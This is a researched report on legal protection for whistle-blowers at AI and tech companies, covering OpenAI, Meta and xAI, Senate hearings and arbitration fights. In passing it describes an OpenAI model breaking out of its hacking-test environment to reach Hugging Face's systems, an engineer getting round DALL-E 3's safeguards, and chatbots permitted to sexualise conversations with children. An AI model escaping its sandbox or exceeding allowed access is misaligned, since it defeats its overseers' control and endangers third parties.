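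OpenAI did not adopt the commitments. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. She pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April and a board safety committee formed about a week earlier. Google did not comment.

### Whether existing law already covers these dangers

The signatories argued that ordinary whistle-blower protection was not enough because it covers reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. The obvious reply is that a company releasing a dangerous model will often break some existing law, usually by misleading someone.

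An AI company might mislead investors, for instance by raising money while hiding an alarming test result. But legal protection for workers who report securities fraud has gaps. In a 2018 case against the property company Digital Realty, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects workers who report investor fraud to Congress, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI had none.

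Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about its products, which might include a false claim to have tested a model thoroughly. That law does not protect workers who report the deception, but California's general whistle-blower statute does, because it covers reports to the government of violations of federal as well as state law. An engineer in San Francisco who reasonably believes that her employer is lying to customers about safety therefore already has some protection if she reports it. Since AI companies publish many promises about safety, the statute probably covers a good share of the cases that worried the signatories.

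Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, defend the signatories with a hypothetical case. A company finds in a routine test that its new model can help carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model with safeguards that staff consider easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it "highly uncertain" that this is illegal, and doubt that an employee who reported it confidentially to a government agency could win a case if the company fired her.

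The example is weaker than it needs to be, because existing law is most likely to reach the false public statement. If the company kept quiet about the test instead, the worker would be in the same position as the contracted tester. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that New York, like Illinois, would protect an employee who reported such a danger. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California.

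Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They suggest that an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body might have struggled to name a law that the company was breaking at that point. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about the file-sharing service Napster, which opened in 1999. By the time the courts had ruled against it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005.

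The letter therefore overstated a real gap. A worker could also find it hard to tell whether her case fell into that gap, and she could lose her job if she judged wrongly. California has since passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects some reports of catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken.

Shane Jones, who managed software engineers at Microsoft, tried the consumer protection route before the letter appeared. In December 2023 he found a way round the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. In January 2024 he wrote to the attorney general of Washington, his home state, and to members of Congress, including the state's two senators.

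In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the Microsoft tool built on the model. He said it produced violent and sexualised images from harmless requests, and that Microsoft still marketed it as suitable for all ages. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had used as examples, and he kept his job.

His case was easier than most. Anyone could use the product and reproduce his results, so he did not need confidential documents, and his complaint about the age rating fell under a law that a regulator already enforced. An engineer worried about an unreleased model would have had neither advantage.

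### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 whistle-blowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC about the contracts. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break the rule even if nobody has obeyed it or been harmed by it.

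Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter workers from blowing the whistle even when the agreements are unenforceable, because workers do not know they are unenforceable.

According to ThePrint, the complainants alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal regulators, and that its non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement. One of them told The Washington Post that the contracts signalled that the company did not want staff to talk to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quoted a statement in which OpenAI replied that its whistle-blower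 policy protected the right to make protected disclosures. The policy was not public at the time.

If the allegations were accurate, the complaint was strong. The rule also applies to private companies, such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistle-blower rewards. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. No action against OpenAI has become public, and AIWI found no sign of one. The SEC does not normally announce when it opens or drops an investigation, so the lack of public action proves little about the complaint's merits.

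A victory would also have had narrow effects, because Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law and does not cover a conversation with a senator about a dangerous model.

Legislators reacted faster than the SEC. That July, five senators wrote to ask Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision that could penalise staff for raising concerns, and to explain how the company measured progress on its safety promises. In August, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to ask about SEC investigations, changes to the agreements, and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The last question was the most useful, since the answer would have shown whether the consent clause was ever used.

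Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent their own letter accusing OpenAI of putting commercial success before transparency and safety. They quoted the Right to Warn letter as a statement of lost confidence in OpenAI, but that letter does not criticise OpenAI by name. The words they quoted were close to what Kokotajlo had said about his own resignation. None of the congressional letters was a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how much to answer.

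### The hearing of 17 September 2024

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspective". Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had also chaired Frances Haugen's Senate hearing. All four witnesses had left the companies they discussed, and nobody testified on OpenAI's behalf.

William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems that might be more capable than people. He told the senators that AGI could arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigour. A few days earlier, the company had released a model called o1, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known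 biological threat, according to the company's own tests.

Saunders's most specific claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The committee could hardly have obtained such first-hand evidence from published documents. His claim also shows why the legal gap mattered, since poor security at a private AI company was not clearly an offence. His estimate of when AGI might arrive was a forecast that many experts disputed.

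Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid". She left the board when he returned days later. She told the senators that the leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI, and that outsiders often mistook this for marketing. She said her time on the board had taught her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when a great deal of money is at stake. She asked for whistle-blower protection, transparency rules, independent audits, clearer liability, and more technical expertise in government.

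David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections, misinformation and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, was now advising a Californian campaign on technology and democracy. He called voluntary self-regulation a myth and said remedies already existed in bills before the Senate and in a plan by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, to license developers of the most powerful models. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021 and who now worked at Hugging Face, asked for protection and practical help for workers who wanted to disclose that a company was developing a high-risk system without proper transparency.

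Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) transcribed the exchange on whistle-blowing law. Saunders said staff did not know which part of the government would understand their concerns or could act on them. He wanted a named point of contact, and protection for reporting suspected harm to society as well as suspected crimes. Mitchell said she had taught herself the difference between whistle-blowing and breaking a non-disclosure agreement. She suggested an agency that workers could call with hypothetical questions, and a briefing on whistle-blowing for new staff.

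Toner said that the lack of regulation weakened whistle-blower protection. Workers have to guess whether a problem is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC, and they have few other options if no statute forbids the practice. She said the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features into a product might be unethical and harmful but still fall outside a strict reading of whistle-blower law.

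The Senate did not act on this in 2024. In May 2025 Grassley, by then chair of the full Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

### What OpenAI's policy provides in 2026

OpenAI published its three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contract workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. It distinguishes misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns". A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society, even if no law is involved. Good faith means a reasonable belief.

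OpenAI staff can report to a manager, the compliance team or the anonymous hotline. They can also go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The listed authorities include "legislative authorities such as Congress", which goes beyond what the Right to Warn signatories had asked for.

The policy, however, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct that colleagues should report. A separate section allows public disclosure in the European Union in limited circumstances, because EU law requires it. OpenAI (2026) adds in a summary on its website that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

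AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of its kind that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI found that it wholly or partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent OpenAI on the earlier version. It praised the deadlines, under which the company aims to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. In the policy's text, however, those deadlines apply to reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, the compliance team promises only to report back when its review has ended. That review, which is not a formal investigation, checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information, so it may conclude that they knew about the danger and accepted it.

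AIWI's main reservation was about enforcement. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a company policy does not necessarily give a worker a right to sue. Workers cannot appeal to the board's safety committee, and the company might be able to withhold records of its investigation from a court because its lawyers took part. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in the month it published the new policy. She had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the policy does not provide for an independent body to decide.

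Most competitors have published less. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, Anthropic and xAI answered that they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since released a policy on breaches of its safety framework. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that no non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement can prevent a report about safety. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten on this point, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

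If the contracted tester had worked on an OpenAI model, the policy would cover them as a service provider and allow them to report a concern to Congress even if it involved no offence. But they would have no clear right to sue if OpenAI ended the contract. It is also unclear whether they could disclose confidential test results, because OpenAI lifts its ban on revealing trade secrets only for "protected disclosures", and American law may not protect a report to Congress about a danger that broke no law.

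## Meta's arbitration order against a Senate witness, 2025

Meta went to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement term, whereas OpenAI had given up its own terms within a week of their exposure. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's global public policy from 2011 until the company dismissed her in August 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, went on sale in the United States on 11 March 2025. The next day an arbitrator, acting under her severance agreement, ordered her to stop promoting it. Four weeks later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

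### The severance agreement

*Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she later filed against Meta, sets out the main terms of her agreement with the company. She had promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her own departure. She could express good-faith opinions in later jobs only if they were not disparaging. Meta promised in return not to issue disparaging statements about her. Any dispute would go to the American Arbitration Association, a private body. She also gave up any money from a claim that a government agency might bring on her behalf. Her lawyers read this as a waiver of whistle-blower rewards, the kind of term for which the SEC fined Monolith.

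She says she had no real choice about signing the agreement. Her dismissal had cost her 13,167 unvested share units, worth about $8 million at 2026 prices. She was still having treatment for complications from childbirth, and Meta would let her keep her health cover and claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs only if she signed. She says Meta then repaid only about $18,000, and so broke the agreement first.

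Meta argues that the witness agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). If so, her position was weaker than that of OpenAI's former staff, who received nothing new for their silence.

Part of her case rests on Meta's later promises. In 2018 the company announced that it would no longer force staff to arbitrate claims of sexual harassment, and she alleges that Joel Kaplan, her manager, harassed her. An internal investigation cleared him in 2017, and Meta calls her allegations misleading and unfounded. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. She took this to cover her own contract, but a court could read it as describing only the agreements Meta was using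 in 2022.

### The emergency order

The publisher, Macmillan, announced the book on 5 March 2025. On 6 March Meta's lawyers sent Macmillan a letter that raised the possibility of a defamation claim. The next day Meta instead began arbitration under the severance agreement, and it has never sued for defamation. This change made Meta's task easier, because a true statement cannot be defamatory but can still break a promise not to criticise.

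The emergency hearing took place on 11 March without Wynn-Williams. She says Meta sent notice only to an old email address that it knew she no longer used, then sent the order to her current one and to her home in London. KQED reported that the arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found Meta likely to win its claim and likely to suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. He made no finding on whether the book was accurate.

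Gowen's order barred her from making disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them to be true. It also required her to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its distribution and retract her earlier criticism. The order applied to her lawyers too, but not to Macmillan, which had signed no agreement with Meta. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reports that Macmillan said it would go on promoting the book, and that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone presented the ruling as proof that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published". The ruling did not establish that the book was false or defamatory, because Gowen had not examined its claims.

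On 31 March, Gowen refused to lift the order, in the ruling that most concerned legislatures. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, quotes him as writing that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators" in the United States and Europe. He reasoned that nothing would stop the legislators or their aides from "parroting" her allegations to the public. But legislatures investigate companies partly to tell the public what they find, so by this reasoning almost any conversation with a legislator would breach the order. Gowen appears to have left room for formal testimony, since he wrote only of informal discussions.

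### What she told the Senate

On 9 April Wynn-Williams appeared, apparently by invitation, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing, which examined Meta's dealings with foreign governments and whether its past statements to Congress were true. In a 78-page report filed with the SEC a year earlier, she had accused the company of giving false testimony to Congress at least three times.

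She told the senators that Facebook had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build censorship tools while trying to enter the Chinese market. She also said the company had been willing to give the Chinese government access to users' data and, under pressure from Beijing, had removed the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese critic of the party living in the United States. She had first-hand knowledge of some of this because Kaplan had put her temporarily in charge of China policy in January 2017. Her lawsuit quotes an internal warning that staff would be responsible for responses about user data "that could lead to death, torture and incarceration".

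Her evidence on AI was weaker. She said that from 2015 Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, to help China compete with American companies. She drew "a straight line" from those briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama, Meta's family of AI models. She could speak about the briefings as an insider, but Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, more than five years after she left. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Meta replied that its terms forbid military use and that this use was unauthorised. Because Meta lets outsiders download and adapt Llama models, the researchers could have obtained the model without any briefing in 2015. The case therefore supports criticism of open release more than it supports her claim about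 the briefings.

Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said that Mark Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China and that the company did not operate its services there. Wynn-Williams accused him of building an $18 billion business in China. Both statements can be true, because Meta earned about that much in 2024 from Chinese advertisers who wanted to reach people in other countries. Meta's reply did not settle the most serious question, because a company that never launched in China could still have offered its government access to data in the hope of launching.

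### Whether a contract can stop testimony to Congress

An arbitrator can bind only the people who agreed to arbitration, so Gowen could not bind Macmillan or forbid a Senate committee to hear a witness. If the other side refuses to comply with an arbitrator's order, the company that won it must ask a court to enforce it, and courts can refuse when a contract conflicts with public policy. In 1996 a federal appeals court stopped the drug company Astra from enforcing settlement terms that barred workers from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The argument for protecting testimony to Congress is at least as strong, but no court has decided the point in Wynn-Williams's case.

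A subpoena largely removes the witness's legal risk. Defying one is a crime, committees do not accept a private confidentiality agreement as an excuse, and a court would be very unlikely to award damages against someone for obeying the law. Committees therefore sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to a witness who is willing to talk but has signed such an agreement. A witness who testifies voluntarily is at greater risk, because the company can argue that she chose to break the agreement.

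The risk is greatest before any hearing. Committee staff usually talk informally to a possible witness to find out what she knows before the chair decides whether to call her. Gowen's ruling of 31 March treated these conversations as forbidden. The contracted tester would face the same difficulty if the testing contract contained similar clauses. The tester could not safely speak to the committee without a subpoena, which the committee would have no reason to issue until it had heard from the tester.

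American law protects private-sector witnesses before Congress unevenly:

- **Obstruction and witness tampering.** It is a crime to obstruct a congressional inquiry by threats or corrupt means, or to use intimidation to make a witness withhold testimony. Prosecutors must prove intent, and a company could reply that it was only enforcing a contract it believed to be valid.
- **Retaliation.** A federal crime of retaliation covers harm to a person's livelihood, but only when she has given truthful information about a federal offence to a law enforcement officer. The equivalent offence for testimony to Congress covers only bodily injury, damage to property and threats of either.
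- **Employment law.** Federal employees have had a statutory right to give information to Congress since 1912, but private workers have no general equivalent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does cover reports of investor fraud at listed companies such as Meta, but it deals mainly with retaliation at work, and Wynn-Williams had left more than seven years earlier.
- **Defamation.** A company generally cannot sue a witness for defamation over her testimony to a committee. This immunity does not clearly cover a claim for breach of contract.

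Laws against forced arbitration also only partly fit Wynn-Williams's case. They usually let workers take their own claims to court, as the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would for retaliation, but Meta brought the claim in this case. Wynn-Williams relied on the Ending Forced Arbitration Act of 2022, which lets people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration. An AI engineer who reported only a dangerous model could not use that law.

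### The $50,000 claim and the legislators' response

At the April hearing, Hawley said Meta had threatened Wynn-Williams with $50,000 in damages each time she mentioned Facebook in public, even if what she said was true. In September 2025, the Labour MP Louise Haigh, a former transport secretary, told the House of Commons that Meta was trying to fine Wynn-Williams $50,000 for every breach and that she was on the brink of bankruptcy.

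Meta is asking the arbitrator for $50,000 in liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. This is not a fine, and it does not apply to every mention of the company. Meta is also seeking further damages and any income from the book that resulted from the breaches. In September 2025 it said that the witness had not had to pay anything. In March 2026 it separately requested $1,500 for each alleged breach of Gowen's order, plus legal fees.

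American senators also wrote to Meta several times, including in a letter of 14 April 2025 about its "efforts to silence whistleblowers". In May Senator Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg about Wynn-Williams's harassment allegations. Heidi Swartz, a senior Meta lawyer, replied that Kaplan's personal conduct was "above reproach" and criticised Wynn-Williams's behaviour and performance. While the order stood, Wynn-Williams could not easily answer Swartz in public.

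Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek penalties for the testimony. Its March 2026 request concerned public events in Britain, where she says she spoke about AI, internet regulation and digital warfare without mentioning Meta or the book. But the order reduced what other legislatures could hear from her. She says she declined hundreds of invitations, including some from the British and European parliaments.

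The arbitrator who took over the case said in April 2026 that Sarah Wynn-Williams would probably break the order if she voluntarily appeared where she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale and that her presence would encourage people to buy it. On 31 May she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales and said nothing. According to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Legal Threat Forces Facebook Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams into Silence*, Meta denied trying to silence her and said the restriction was "an arbitrator's order". An arbitrator did issue the order, but Meta had asked for it, and in June Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her for the silent appearance too.

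### Where the dispute stands

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026, asking the judge to cancel the order as a breach of the First Amendment and to halt the arbitration. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell books (Fortune, 2026). On 4 September the judge ruled against her, finding that she had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking full part in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). Because the ruling was based on her delay, it gives little guidance on whether an arbitrator may restrict a former employee's conversations with legislators.

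Two recent decisions by the federal appeals court for California bear on any appeal. In August 2026 it allowed an employee to leave arbitration after a year because she had only just found evidence that her treatment was linked to her sex, according to Seyfarth's *Arbitration Is Not Always The Last Stop*. The court kept the ordinary rule that people can lose a right they knowingly fail to use. That does not help Wynn-Williams, who knew about the alleged harassment from the start. In November, in a case against SpaceX, the court held that workers can escape arbitration without first showing that their harassment claim is legally sufficient, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Pleading Standard Test for EFAA Arbitration Exception*. This would help her show that the 2022 Act covers her case, but it would not excuse her delay.

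The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. No result appears to have become public by early December.

### The researchers' hearing of September 2025

Meta responded differently to Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two other former employees who testified that year. Both had studied how people used the company's virtual reality headsets. On 9 September 2025 they told the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law that Meta had suppressed research showing that children faced sexual approaches and other abuse in virtual reality. The same subcommittee had heard the OpenAI witnesses a year earlier.

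The two witnesses belonged to a group of two current and two former Meta employees who had given Congress thousands of pages of internal messages, presentations and memos. Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit legal organisation that had represented Frances Haugen, handled the disclosure. The Washington Post published the allegations the day before the hearing. Because Congress already had the documents, senators could question the two witnesses about them, and the current employees did not have to appear.

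Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, his superiors ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes. Savage said that Meta knew many young children used the headsets despite its age rules, and that it discouraged researchers from finding out more. The group alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening and sometimes blocking sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures in 2021. Sophie Zhang had warned the British committee the same year that a legal duty to report risks would create a similar incentive.

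Meta said the group had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on subjects including young people's safety. It added that global privacy regulations require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. This may explain the deletion in Germany, but not why lawyers would stop researchers from asking certain questions. The number of approved studies is also inconclusive, since Meta did not say how many studies its lawyers had changed or refused.

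No arbitration against Sattizahn or Savage has become public. Both had specialist lawyers before the press named them, whereas no one represented Wynn-Williams at the hearing that led to the order against her. Meta also based much of its case against her on the promotion of her book, and Sattizahn and Savage had no book to sell.

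## Anonymous disclosures to journalists, 2025 and 2026

The two current Meta employees who worked with Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage gave documents to Congress but kept their names out of the press. Other insiders at AI companies speak only to journalists, on condition of anonymity, and as far as anyone knows never approach a legislature, so lawmakers learn of the matter from the news.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

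In April 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) published 22 cases in which insiders at AI and technology companies had raised concerns. It chose them from more than 70 cases, keeping those that concerned AI safety or the frontier AI companies. Six cases have a named whistle-blower. Five are those of Haugen, Poulson, Gebru, Jones, and Kokotajlo with the other Right to Warn signatories. The sixth is that of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he is still unemployed.

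The other 16 cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws them from 30 that the group tracked in that period, and most reached the public through the press. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces named disclosure. That may be true, but the group collected no anonymous cases from earlier years, so its figures cannot show that anonymous disclosures have become more common.

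AIWI found that most of the named insiders complained inside the company first, and that all six cases had some effect on the company. But it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and few people would have heard of a case that had none. In the anonymous cases, it found shrinking safety teams, failures to protect children at several companies, and efforts to deter leaks. It attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although its own list contains seven OpenAI cases and six xAI cases.

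AIWI worked from public sources and invited the named whistle-blowers to check their stories, but did not contact the companies. It also campaigns for stronger protection and helps insiders who are deciding whether to speak, so it has an interest in showing that speaking up works. Some cases fit the collection poorly. One, about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, relies partly on government officials, and another concerns slow progress on OpenAI's data centres. The collection is more useful as a guide to the journalism than as evidence of its effects.

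### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its main models from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, including someone who was testing OpenAI's o3 model. According to AIWI, the coverage also reported that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, and that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released.

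OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that the versions it tested were almost identical to the released ones. Both answers are plausible. A week of automated testing may cover more than a month of manual work, so the number of days alone does not show that the tests got worse. The two-month figure is stronger evidence, because it suggests that some dangers take time to find. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Such rules do not show how much time the testers had.

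A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Eight sources are therefore better than one, but each may have seen only part of the process.

No American law set a minimum time for such tests, so the sources had no obvious offence to report. Any outside tester among them would have been in almost the same position as the contracted tester. AIWI credits the story with prompting scrutiny in Congress, but does not identify a letter or hearing.

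### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) describes the document as more than 200 pages long and says it told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed false medical information and arguments that demeaned people by race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

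Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters began asking questions, before the story appeared. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and contrary to company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to release the new version. AIWI attributes the leak to an anonymous Meta employee, but Reuters did not say in its story who had supplied the document.

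Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day in the Senate subcommittee that had heard Sarah Wynn-Williams in April. In his letter to Mark Zuckerberg (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025), Hawley asked for every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, and reports on risks to minors. He also requested Meta's statements on the subject to Congress and regulators, and records showing who had decided to change the rules and why. Meta had until 19 September to reply. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent his own letter, and his office pointed out that he had already written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023.

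On 25 August, the National Association of Attorneys General announced that 44 attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, had signed a letter about children's safety. Quartz counted signatories from 42 states and two territories. They cited the "recent revelations" about Meta and promised to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's office, the letter went to 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not written the Meta document.

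Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing in mid-September. Zuckerberg declined to testify, and the witnesses were experts and three parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots. Their testimony led Hawley to widen the inquiry and demand documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

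In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban minors from AI companions. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and that it was awaiting a full Senate vote in late May. The parents and their lawsuits probably influenced the bill more than the leak did. Megan Garcia, one of the mothers who testified, had sued Character.AI long before Reuters published the document. But the leak gave senators the immediate reason to open the inquiry at which she spoke.

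### Reports from xAI's workers

Business Insider (2025) reported in September on workers who reviewed material to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. It said xAI had made Grok deliberately provocative, with a flirtatious avatar and a "spicy" setting for images and videos. According to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, twelve current and former workers told the site that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One had quit because of the amount of explicit material.

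AIWI's summary is less careful. AIWI writes that more than 30 workers reported that Grok had produced abuse images, but 30 is roughly the number the site interviewed. It also writes that other AI companies filed 67,000 reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. Tangermann gives 67,000 as the total number of reports involving generative AI that the centre received. Neither error affects the most damaging figure, which is that xAI filed no reports that year.

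Senators could check this figure. In April 2026 Chuck Grassley wrote to xAI about child exploitation, and Fernández (2026) replied for the company that it had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. He added that the centre had complained late that year about a lack of useful details in xAI's reports, and that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. The letter gave no monthly figures, so Grassley could not tell whether the increase began before or after the story. But the letter was a signed statement, and the committee could compare it with the centre's own records.

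The problem grew after xAI added its image editor to the social network X in December 2025. Over nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The documents for a House Judiciary Committee meeting in February 2026 included the article. That month former staff told the press that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. OpenAI had dozens of people doing similar work.

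AIWI claims that the workers' accounts from September triggered criminal investigations in France and Malaysia, and notes that French police searched the company's offices days after the Washington Post story. But French prosecutors had been investigating X since 2025, and the images themselves caused the international protest. The September report is better described as a warning that xAI did not adequately act on.

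A court may still examine the workers' warnings. New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December 2026, alleging that they released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users (Anews, *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question staff under oath.

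### What a legislature gains and loses

An anonymous source can alert a legislature quickly. Hawley opened his investigation one day after Reuters published its report, partly because Meta had already confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine. The source did not need to hire a lawyer or prepare for a hearing. Reporters can also combine accounts from many people who still work at a company and would not agree to testify.

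The detail in a disclosure can be as valuable as its speed. Reuters reported the document's title, its length and the departments that had approved it, and Hawley put the title at the top of his list of demands.

A committee cannot question an anonymous source, and the reporter will normally refuse to identify them. British legislators could weigh Frances Haugen's evidence partly because she told them which subjects she had not worked on. With an unnamed source, they have only the reporter's description, such as "a person familiar with the matter". If several unnamed people give the same account, legislators cannot find out whether they saw the events independently or heard about them from each other. Lying to a reporter is also not a crime, whereas lying to a congressional committee can be.

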